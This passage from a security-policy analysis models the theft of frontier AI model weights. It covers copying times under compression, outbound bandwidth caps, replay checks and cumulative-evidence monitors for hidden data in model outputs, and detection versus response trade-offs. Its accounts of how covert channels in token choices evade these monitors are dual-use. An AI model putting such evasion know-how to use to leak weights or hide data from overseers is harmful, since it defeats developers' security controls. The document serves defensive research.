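| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending each user one image per day shortens the time needed to copy out the weights by a factor of 51. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only text, and producing images and speech elsewhere. This works only if separate models produce the images and speech.

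With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, the compressed text-only copy would take 51 years. Checking the identity of new customers could therefore slow a thief as much as cutting bandwidth a hundredfold would.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their p does not depend on how active the attacker is, so the formula leaves out any trade-off between speed and stealth. It also leaves out the computing power needed to compress the weights on the developer's own servers, which could reveal the attacker.

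If containment takes r days instead of being immediate, the attacker has to stay undetected only for the first T − r days, so the chance of success is (1 − p)^(T − r). For the 187.5-day copy with p at 1%, a ten-day response raises the chance of success from 15% to 17%. For the 3.7-day copy, a ten-day response would always come too late.

Containment can be much quicker than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors obtained an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026 and the company contained the incident within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but a thief who needed 187.5 days would not have finished before Anthropic contained the incident.

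### How far the weights can shrink

Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, but a thief can accept a copy that is damaged and slow to unpack, then repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
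| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01% of what the model's developer had used. Random weights given the same training still performed at chance level, so the compressed weights had kept most of the model's learned information.

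The larger model did much worse, losing 9.3 points at 7-fold compression. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. When the team compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, the weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but the team did not test how well the compressed model worked.

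Neither experiment shows that a thief could compress a frontier model 32-fold and still have a model close to the original. At 28-fold, the smaller Qwen model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The table shows how much the assumed compression affects the text-only theft.

| Compression | Copying time | Success, p = 0.1% | Success, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 days | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
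| 4-fold | 1,500 days | 22% | Almost 0 |
| 14-fold | 431 days | 65% | 1.3% |
| 32-fold | 187.5 days | 83% | 15% |
| 160-fold | 37.5 days | 96% | 69% |

Developers commonly run their models at half or a quarter of the original size anyway, so 1,500 days is a more realistic starting point than 6,000.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress by adding a penalty during training. The compressed weights were 3% to 10% larger, which would extend a copying time of 187.5 days to 206 at most. Another defence changes the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied on different days do not fit together. In their tests, an attacker could easily undo the changes to a single layer, but rebuilding the whole model looked much harder.

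They preferred a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer loaded that copy. It survived a short period of further training, though they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark does not slow the thief, but it could help date the theft if the stolen model turned up later, which investigators of real intrusions often cannot do.

### Setting an outbound limit

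An outbound limit sets a minimum copying time even if nobody is watching. To make copying 3.6 terabytes take a year, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at 0.91 megabits per second. If the thief can compress the weights 32-fold, the cap would have to be 28.5 kilobits per second, about the speed of a dial-up modem in the 1990s.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, proposes a cap of this kind. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each at a single site. Hardware at the boundary would limit outgoing data, so that the cap holds even if other defences fail and nobody notices the theft. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave, and calls for other controls if it is not.

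That assumption suits a model that a company uses internally to automate its own research, a primary use case for the draft, but it is much less safe for a public chatbot. In Brown and colleagues' example, 100 million users receive 3 terabytes of text a day, and the developer can't set the cap any lower without cutting users off. A thief who could use all of that capacity would send out the full weights in 1.2 days, or the compressed weights in 54 minutes. The estimate of 187.5 days depends on limiting the thief to 0.2% of the accounts and a tenth of the bits. For a public service, most of the delay therefore comes from monitoring, and the cap mainly ensures that the thief has no spare capacity to use.

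Developers can lower the cap if they send less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from responses before they leave the enclave. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) propose compressing the responses, because text generally shrinks much more than weights do. Their best practical lossless method reduced chatbot text to about a tenth of its size, compressing it nearly twice as much as a language model without their additions. If this allowed the developer in the example to cut its cap tenfold, the 54 minutes would become 9 hours.

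They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. On the easier tests, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers that the small model had got wrong and a stronger one had got right. On the harder tests, it corrected 7% to 38%. But on most of the easier tests, the small model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so checking its own work accounted for much of the gain.

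Under the draft standard, any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this requirement may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

#### What developers disclose

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its weights. It aims to lower the limits until even an attacker who has taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected. The limits also make a large copy show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

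Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the controls experimental and a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which may eventually be necessary. It gives no figure for the limits. The safeguards it describes were not meant to stop state hackers who target the company, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. These attackers are the most likely to be patient enough to spend months copying the weights.

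Anthropic's employees have since co-written the study of compressed responses and two papers on detecting weights hidden in ordinary traffic. There is much less evidence about other developers. The draft standard credits OpenAI's head of information security and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud as contributors, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. Their contributions do not show whether those companies limit outbound data.

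### Replaying responses on a trusted server

In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues divided thefts into fast, intermediate and slow ones. They designed a check that forces a thief either to send data quickly and get caught or to send it slowly enough to stay hidden, in which case the model may be obsolete before the copy is complete.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each partly at random. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so another server with the same model, input and seed should choose almost exactly the same tokens. In the proposed system, the developer logs every input, output and seed. A separate, trusted server then replays a random sample of the responses and looks for tokens the model would not have chosen.

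Replaying a response takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted server can check every token position at once. The server also needs to check only a random sample of responses. If 1% of responses carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

An honest server does not match the replay perfectly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the tests, about 2% of tokens could have come out differently. A thief who wants to stay hidden can send data only by choosing among tokens that the check would accept. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much information those choices could carry in four open models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was less than 0.5% of the maximum, which would slow the thief more than 200-fold. Most real thieves would probably send less than this, but a thief might find prompts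 that produce an unusual number of tokens that could come out differently.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. For 500-token responses, 1% would mean about five false flags per response, and 0.01% would mean about one false flag in every 20 responses. At the scale of a public chatbot, a developer couldn't investigate all the flags by hand at either rate, but the lower rate would leave far fewer to sort automatically.

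The paper's example of the slowdown also has a problem with units. The paper says a 1-terabyte model would take about a day to copy with "1000Gb" of traffic per day, and more than 200 days with the check. These figures are right if Gb means gigabytes, but it normally means gigabits, which would make them 8 days and more than 1,600 days. The paper probably means gigabytes, because elsewhere it assumes a terabyte of text per day.

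The 200-fold figure compares the hidden thief with one who can use the full capacity of every token, about 16 bits. Brown and colleagues' thief uses only about 3.6 bits per token. Cutting that to 0.08 bits, which is 0.5% of 16, would slow the thief 45-fold. Sending out the compressed copy would then take about 23 years instead of 187.5 days.

The check works only if the attacker does not control the trusted server, alter the logs, choose the seeds or predict which responses the server will replay. Rinberg and colleagues suggest making the trusted server simple and isolated, which is feasible because it does not have to be fast. The check only detects hidden data, so the developer still has to respond, for example by slowing down the suspicious accounts or isolating the server that produced the responses.

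### Adding up weak evidence

An attacker who copies the weights out slowly may leave too little evidence in any single response to be detected. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore built a monitor that adds up the evidence across responses.

It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each response, bets that it will contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor sets the odds from trusted traffic so that the gambler cannot expect to make money if the server is honest. Suppose an honest server produces such a mismatch in at most 5% of responses. The largest permitted bet then multiplies the gambler's money by 10.5 if a mismatch appears and halves it otherwise, so the average multiplier at a 5% rate is exactly 1.

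A gambler with no advantage has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever turning $1 into $200, however long the betting continues. The monitor therefore raises the alarm when the balance reaches $200. Allowing for errors in the measured odds, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, even if a developer checks it after every response.

The monitor places seven bets, on mismatches that are progressively harder to explain by rounding, and averages the results. A single bet on any mismatch at all would achieve little, because between 41% and 87% of honest responses contain at least one.

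Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against two attackers. The weaker one does not know the seed, so its changes often appear where rounding is unlikely to explain them. The monitor caught this attacker every time, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model, with no false alarms. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where detection took longest, only about 60 bytes would have leaked by then. The developer would have almost the entire copying time left to respond.

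The stronger attacker knows the seed and makes changes only where an honest server might also differ. The table shows how often the monitor caught this attacker within 250 responses at three speeds, with bits leaked per token in brackets.

| Model | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
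| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

Untampered copies of the last two models produce more mismatches that are hard to explain, which makes theft harder to detect. Both models send each token through only some of their parts, and rounding may change which parts they use. This could explain the mismatches, but four models are too few to establish the cause.

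The monitor's misses may not matter much for weight theft. At 0.046 bits per token, the fastest leak that the monitor usually missed, the thief that Brown and colleagues describe would need about 40 years to send the compressed weights.

More data might also help the monitor. It had only 125 honest responses to set the odds from, so it had to allow for a true rate of up to 5.6% even for a type of mismatch that never appeared among them. With 12,500 responses, that limit would fall to 0.06%. A public service produces that many very quickly, but the developer must be sure that the server was honest at the time, and must recalibrate the monitor whenever the hardware, the software or the mix of prompts changes.

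Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising the alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classification labels "dangerous". This rule never caught the weaker attacker but raised a false alarm in nearly every run of 250 honest responses. Such a run contains around 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so even a 0.01% false-positive rate would produce at least five false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how to combine evidence from separate tokens, so the result counts against the first-token rule, not against their limit on how much an undetected thief can send.

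For each model and attack, the researchers drew 1,000 runs from the same 250 responses, so a 100% detection rate is not based on 1,000 independent attacks. They also did not test a frontier model.

### Ways around the limit

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. The full weights (3.6 terabytes) would fit on a portable drive, and the compressed weights (112.5 gigabytes) on a USB stick. The draft standard adds to this risk by moving large transfers to physical media, which the developer then has to guard. The standard requires two people to be present in the areas that hold the weights. Anthropic requires a second person to approve each employee's access to weights, which makes it harder for one dishonest or careless employee to take them.

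The thief may also find another network route. Rinberg and colleagues mention developers' machines, training jobs and backup systems, any of which may hold a copy of the weights. If one of them has an unrestricted 10-gigabit link, copying takes 48 minutes again, however tight the limit on the public servers. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer knows where every copy is.

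Some copies of the weights may sit on other companies' machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that weights are at most as secure as the cloud providers that host them. A cloud provider's employee who copied the weights within the provider's data centre might never send anything across the developer's outbound limit.

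Small secrets are harder to protect, because this defence relies on the weights being large. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who first copies an encrypted backup from a less protected system and then needs only the key. In Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker attacker leaked roughly 34 bits per response. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in eight responses, while the median alarm came after 14. No practical cap on a public service could stop such a small leak, so the developer has to keep the key away from the server. Thiergart and colleagues would store the enclaves' data keys inside the AI chips, where the host computer cannot read them.

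## Faster detection or harder steps

A developer with the budget for one improvement could make each stage of a theft take longer, detect the intruder sooner, or shut the intruder out faster. If the response is instant, equal proportional improvements in the first two have the same effect, because the thief's chance of getting through each stage undetected, μ/(μ + λ), depends only on λ/μ. In the five-stage example, doubling either the detection rate or the average length of every stage lowers the probability of theft from 0.402 to 0.186.

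If response takes time, lengthening the stages of a theft helps more than speeding up detection alone by the same factor, because a slower thief gives defenders more time both to detect the theft and to respond. Doubling the length of every stage has the same effect as doubling the speed of both detection and response.

The table gives the attacker's probability of success in three cases. The first is the five-stage theft, in which each stage takes 2 days on average, detection takes 10 and response takes 1. In the second, the attacker works ten times as fast. The third is the example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, in which a single stage takes 50 seconds on average, detection takes 10 seconds on average and response always takes 30 seconds.

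| Change | Five stages of 2 days | Five stages of 4.8 hours | One stage of 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.962 | 0.543 |
| Detection twice as fast | 0.231 | 0.927 | 0.501 |
| Response twice as fast | 0.423 | 0.944 | 0.383 |
| Stages twice as long | 0.207 | 0.893 | 0.327 |

Faster detection increases the share of attacks that the defender prevents far more than faster response does in the first case, but far less in the third. In the third case, that share rises from 45.7% to 49.9% with faster detection, to 61.7% with faster response, and to 67.3% with a longer stage.

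### Which delay to shorten

Detection accounts for 10 of the 11 days of delay in the first case, while response accounts for 30 of the 40 seconds in the third. When both delays have constant rates, a given percentage improvement always helps more when applied to the slower one. A small improvement changes the outcome only in close races, where the thief would have finished just before containment. In those races, a 1% cut saves more time when applied to the longer delay.

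For one stage and a fixed response time m, the condition is simple. The defender prevents the harm with probability γ/(α + γ) × e^(−αm), where α is the rate of harm and γ the rate of detection. Raising γ by 1% raises this probability by about α/(α + γ) per cent, and cutting m by 1% raises it by about αm per cent. Faster response is therefore the better investment, at equal cost, if

m > 1/(α + γ).

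The right-hand side is the average time until either harm or detection occurs. In the example it is 8.3 seconds, well below the 30-second response time.

The advantage of improving detection over improving response also depends on the attacker's speed. In the five-stage theft, a 1% improvement in detection helps 6.8 times as much as a 1% improvement in response. If the thief works ten times as fast, the ratio falls to 1.5. A fast thief usually fails only when detection and response are both quick, so speeding up one helps little while the other stays slow.

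In the few incidents at AI developers with known dates, detection took much longer than the first response. Detection took weeks in both the Microsoft email intrusion and the Anthropic contractor incident, while the first response took about a day in the former and 90 minutes in the latter. A developer with similar delays would gain little from responding twice as fast.

### What the next dollar buys

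These comparisons assume that every improvement costs the same, which is unlikely. A developer gets the most from its budget if the last dollar spent on each improvement lowers the probability of theft by the same amount. If one improvement would lower it by more, the developer should move money to it. It should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

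Suppose the defender in the five-stage example could double the speed of detection for $3 million a year, double the speed of response for $0.5 million, or double the length of every stage for $10 million.

| Improvement | Fall in probability of theft | Fall per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Faster detection | 21.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Faster response | 2.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Longer stages | 24.0 points | 2.4 points |

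The developer should buy faster detection first, even though longer stages would lower the risk slightly more. A second doubling of detection speed would lower the risk by another 14.6 points, and a third by only 6.0. If the second doubling costs $6 million, it lowers the risk by 2.4 points per $1 million. Faster response now lowers it by 5.0 points per $1 million, so the developer should buy that next.

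Lohn recommends increasing the detection rate (λ), the length of each stage (τ) and the number of stages (N) together, because the value of each depends on the others. In his formula for the risk, e^(−λτN), a small increase in N lowers the risk at the rate λτe^(−λτN), which is close to zero if nobody is watching. The advice suits weak defenders best, because faster detection makes an extra stage more valuable only while λτN is below 1, meaning that the theft takes less time than the average detection. Above 1, each improvement makes the others less valuable because it leaves less risk for them to remove. Lohn suggests plotting the combinations that give equal risk against those that cost the same, but accepts that precise curves may be impossible to calculate.

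### False alarms and analysts' time

Better detection also takes ongoing work, since someone has to investigate the alarms. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives an example of a checker that accepts 90% of correct reports and 1% of incorrect ones. If 1% of the reports are correct, only 47.6% of those it accepts are correct.

Security alerts can be much less reliable than that. At the large security centre mentioned earlier, about 0.01% of alerts related to real attacks. If such a centre received 10,000 alerts a day and used the same checker, about 101 would get through, and fewer than 1% of those would be real. A team that can handle 100 alerts a day would fall further behind each day.

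If a better checker accepted only 0.5% of the false alerts, about 51 a day would get through. In the simple queueing model used earlier, the team would then deal with each alert in 29 minutes on average. Even if this checker missed 20% of real attacks instead of 10%, it would probably be the better choice, because the backlog never clears with the original checker. Adding a second checker may help less if the two tend to fail in the same way, and the paper warns against multiplying their error rates in that case.

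### When to shut down automatically

An automatic shutdown cuts the response time almost to zero, but it also interrupts legitimate work after every false alarm. Let s be the share of alarms that are real, H the cost of an unnecessary shutdown and L the loss from a theft. Let g be the amount by which an immediate shutdown lowers the probability of theft, compared with waiting for an analyst. An automatic shutdown is worthwhile if sgL exceeds (1 − s)H, or

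s > H/(H + gL).

Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs $1 million and a theft $1 billion, and analysts take a day on average to respond. In the five-stage example, a thief detected at the start of the last stage would still finish before they respond one time in three, so g is 0.333. The shutdown is worthwhile if more than 0.3% of alarms are real. A thief detected at the start of the first stage would finish only 0.4% of the time, so the threshold rises to about 20%.

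With the first checker, about 0.9% of alarms are real, so an automatic shutdown would make sense for alarms about copying but not for alarms about a suspicious login. Responding to copying alarms this way would still cause about 111 unnecessary shutdowns for every justified one, and users might not put up with that. A thief could also set off false alarms until the developer turned the system off. Slowing outgoing traffic instead of stopping it would lower H, so a smaller share of alarms would need to be real.

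*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proposes separating the tasks of analyzing evidence and judging it from the authority to act, and from each other. This would make it harder for one mistaken AI system to take a service offline, as happened in the experiments with AI defenders. But each handover slows the response, so this separation suits the early stages better than the last stage.

### Why one hard step may not be enough

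If the developer makes one stage of the five-stage theft take 20 days instead of 2, the probability of theft should fall from 0.446 to 0.179. If the thief can find a way around that stage in 3 days, the probability falls only to 0.412. RAND similarly warns that protection against one kind of attack, such as running unauthorised code, does not make up for gaps in protection against another, such as physical access.

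Spreading the effort across stages helps even if the attacker can't bypass any of them. Adding 10 days to one random stage lowers the probability of theft to 0.243, while adding 2 days to each of the five stages lowers it to 0.207.

Steps that block some attackers outright need a separate calculation. If a step stops a share b of attackers and the rest are no different from those it stops, the probability of theft is (1 − b) times the probability that an attacker wins the race. Blocking half of attackers would lower the probability of theft from 0.446 to 0.223, about as much as doubling the speed of detection. A block also stops attackers whom no sensor would detect, whereas a longer stage only delays them.

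But the attackers who get past a block are usually the better ones. Suppose half of all attackers are ordinary criminals who win the race 20% of the time, and half are skilled spies who win it 69.2% of the time. The average chance of winning is again 0.446. A step that blocks only the criminals lowers the average to 0.346, but the spies still win 69.2% of the time. A developer should work out which attackers can pass each block and calculate the chance of winning for those attackers alone.

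### A game about when to check

The calculations so far assume continuous detection, but many defenders search their networks at intervals. Farhang and Grossklags used the three times from Schwartau's model in a game where the defender decides how often to search.

Farhang and Grossklags had little data on real incidents with which to calibrate their model. Of the 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in the database, only five had an exact time for how long the data theft took: 2 days in two cases, and 7 days, 2 weeks and 2 months in the others. Four of these also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the thief finished before the incident was discovered. The 58 usable containment times averaged 10.5 days. Containment time is supposed to start at the first compromise, but in many records it is shorter than the time to discovery. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that many victims entered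 the time they needed to recover, which would make it closer to a response time.

#### How the game works

An attacker and a defender compete for control of a system. The attacker starts an attack every K days and gains control after the attack time T_A. The defender checks the system every C days. A check takes d days to reveal an intruder, and the defender regains control T_R days after that. A check that begins before the attack finishes finds nothing. Each side tries to maximize the share of time it controls the system, minus the cost of its own actions.

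If the defender checks often enough, so that C is at most K − T_A − d − T_R, the defender's share of control is

1 − (C/2 + d + T_R)/K.

The attacker keeps control until the next check, which comes C/2 days later on average, and then for another d + T_R days. A harder attack takes longer, which delays the start of this period but does not shorten it.

If the defender checks rarely, so that C is at least K + T_A + d + T_R, the share is

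(K/2 + T_A)/C.

The detection and response delays no longer affect the result. After each recovery, the defender keeps control only until the next attack succeeds, so apart from checking more often, the defender can gain time only by making attacks take longer.

Suppose an attack takes 3 days, a check 10 and the response 1.

| | Attack every 60 days, check every 20 | Attack every 20 days, check every 60 |
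|---|---|---|
| Defender's share of control | 65% | 22% |
| Attack takes twice as long | 65% | 27% |
| Check takes half as long | 73% | 22% |

Between these two cases, all three times matter. When attacks are infrequent, the best interval between checks is typically √(2cK), where c is the burden of one check, measured in days of control. So if attacks come a quarter as often, it is best to check half as often.

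Farhang and Grossklags also calculate an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. The attacker attacks every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9, which leaves the defender in control 36% of the time. Under their formula, the defender's payoff is −0.157, because checks and recoveries subtract more from the payoff than control adds. Never checking would give zero, so the example is an equilibrium only if the defender must keep checking.

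#### Checks against a theft of weights

The finding that attack time can be irrelevant does not apply to weight theft, because the attacker in the game loses everything when the defender regains control, while a thief keeps the copied weights. The assumption that a check cannot reveal an unfinished attack would also mean that every theft succeeds.

Suppose instead that a check can find a thief at work, and that thefts start at random points in the schedule. The defender then stops the theft if a check begins at least d + T_R days before the thief finishes. The probability of this is

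(T_A − d − T_R)/C,

up to a maximum of 1, or zero if T_A is below d + T_R. For a theft that takes 20 days, a check and response that take 6 days together, and a check every 28 days, it is 50%. Each day added to the theft, or removed from the check or the response, raises it by 3.6 points. Checking every 14 days would stop every such theft. If the theft takes only 5 days, more frequent checks are useless until the defender makes the check or the response faster.

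### RAND's measures as parts of the race

RAND groups its recommendations for protecting weights by security level and by the part of an organisation each measure covers. Some can also be sorted by whether they speed up detection or make the attacker's steps harder.

| Measure | RAND level | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | 4 | Copying time |
| At least 24 hours to review changes to code that reaches the weights | 4 | Stage time and detection |
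| Two, four and eight independent layers of security | 3, 4 and 5 | Number of stages, mainly as blocks |
| Completely isolated network | 5 | Blocks remote attackers |
| Automated detection of unusual activity | 3 | Detection rate |
| Decoy copies of the weights | 3 | Detection rate |
| Logs that the hardware protects from editing | 4 | Detection rate |
| Qualified team on call at all hours | 2 | Response time |
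| Automatic suspension of accounts after severe misuse | 3 | Response time |
| About 100 security staff | 4 | Detection and response |

RAND intends the 24-hour review to prevent an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. The review makes that stage of the attack last at least a day and gives several people a chance to notice the change.

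The independent layers are less useful for delay than their number suggests, because eight layers do not necessarily give defenders eight periods in which to catch the thief. RAND defines them as layers that should each hold even if all the others fail, which matches Lohn's blockade, a defense that does not depend on time.

A decoy is a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Its alarms should rarely be false, which makes them a good trigger for an automatic shutdown even early in an attack. But RAND reports that many experts think decoys are ineffective, and a thief who can recognise them will avoid them.

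RAND's incident-response measures call for clear procedures, enough money and a qualified team, but do not set a maximum time for containment. The benchmarks for levels 4 and 5 mostly add measures that restrict access or make the systems harder to break into. Level 4 also adds monitoring and staff, but neither level adds a new incident-response category. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures to include than about which contribute most to security, so a developer cannot use the list to decide which to adopt first.

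#### Later work and current policies

In RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider the techniques that make AI systems better, which are much harder than weights to protect by delaying the attacker. A person could pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, and for those, detection during the last stage is nearly worthless. They mainly recommend dividing information, staff and systems into compartments so that few people know everything. They expect the strictest levels of protection to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because the secrets are in people's heads and documents instead of on a few servers.

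Governments could help developers detect intrusions. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power and health care. Their options for AI include sharing intelligence with developers, requiring them to report incidents and having the government test their defences. Shared intelligence could help considerably, since outsiders were the first to report a third of the intrusions in Mandiant's data. Mitch and colleagues think mandatory standards would achieve the most security but also place the heaviest burden on companies.

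Developers say little in public about how quickly they detect or contain intruders. Anthropic's 2025 account of its stricter safeguards highlights limits on outbound data, two-person approval, controls on changes to its systems, and controls on the software its devices can run. The outbound limits make the weights take longer to copy, while the other three measures mainly block an attacker or add a step. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, puts frontier developers broadly at RAND's level 3. RAND's next steps for a company at that level would include the hardware cap, the 24-hour review and the protected logs.

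### Prevention first or detection first

Those who would put prevention first can point out that nobody can take back a stolen copy, and that a barrier works even if no analyst recognises the attack. Their best example is the copying stage. Suppose detection has the 122-day median that Mandiant found for espionage, and response averages a day. A thief with five 2-day stages then succeeds with probability 0.950. Doubling the speed of detection lowers this only to 0.904. Keeping the original detection speed but making the copying take 180 days lowers it to 0.346.

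But delay does not stop a thief whom nobody notices. If no sensor covers the thief's route, the 180 days help only if the model loses its value in that time. An output cap also does not protect copies that the developer has forgotten about. Some of RAND's experts doubt that a public service can limit its output without seriously harming legitimate use.

The argument for improving detection first is that a developer cannot foresee every route a thief might take. A new software flaw may let the thief through a barrier in a second, but the thief still has to move around the network, where better monitoring can catch many different attacks. In the original five-stage example, doubling the length of one stage lowers the probability of theft from 0.446 to 0.382, while doubling the detection rate across all five stages lowers it to 0.231.

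Better monitoring may still be far too slow to stop a fast thief, however. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on AISI's hardest test network was 15.4 hours. If a theft took that long and the response were instant, cutting the median detection time from 14 days to 7 would lower the thief's chance of success only from 97% to 94%.

The espionage example suggests that a developer whose detection is slow would do better to slow down copying before speeding up detection. Doubling the speed of detection lowers the probability of theft by 5 percentage points if copying takes 2 days, but by 23 points, from 0.346 to 0.120, if copying takes 180 days.
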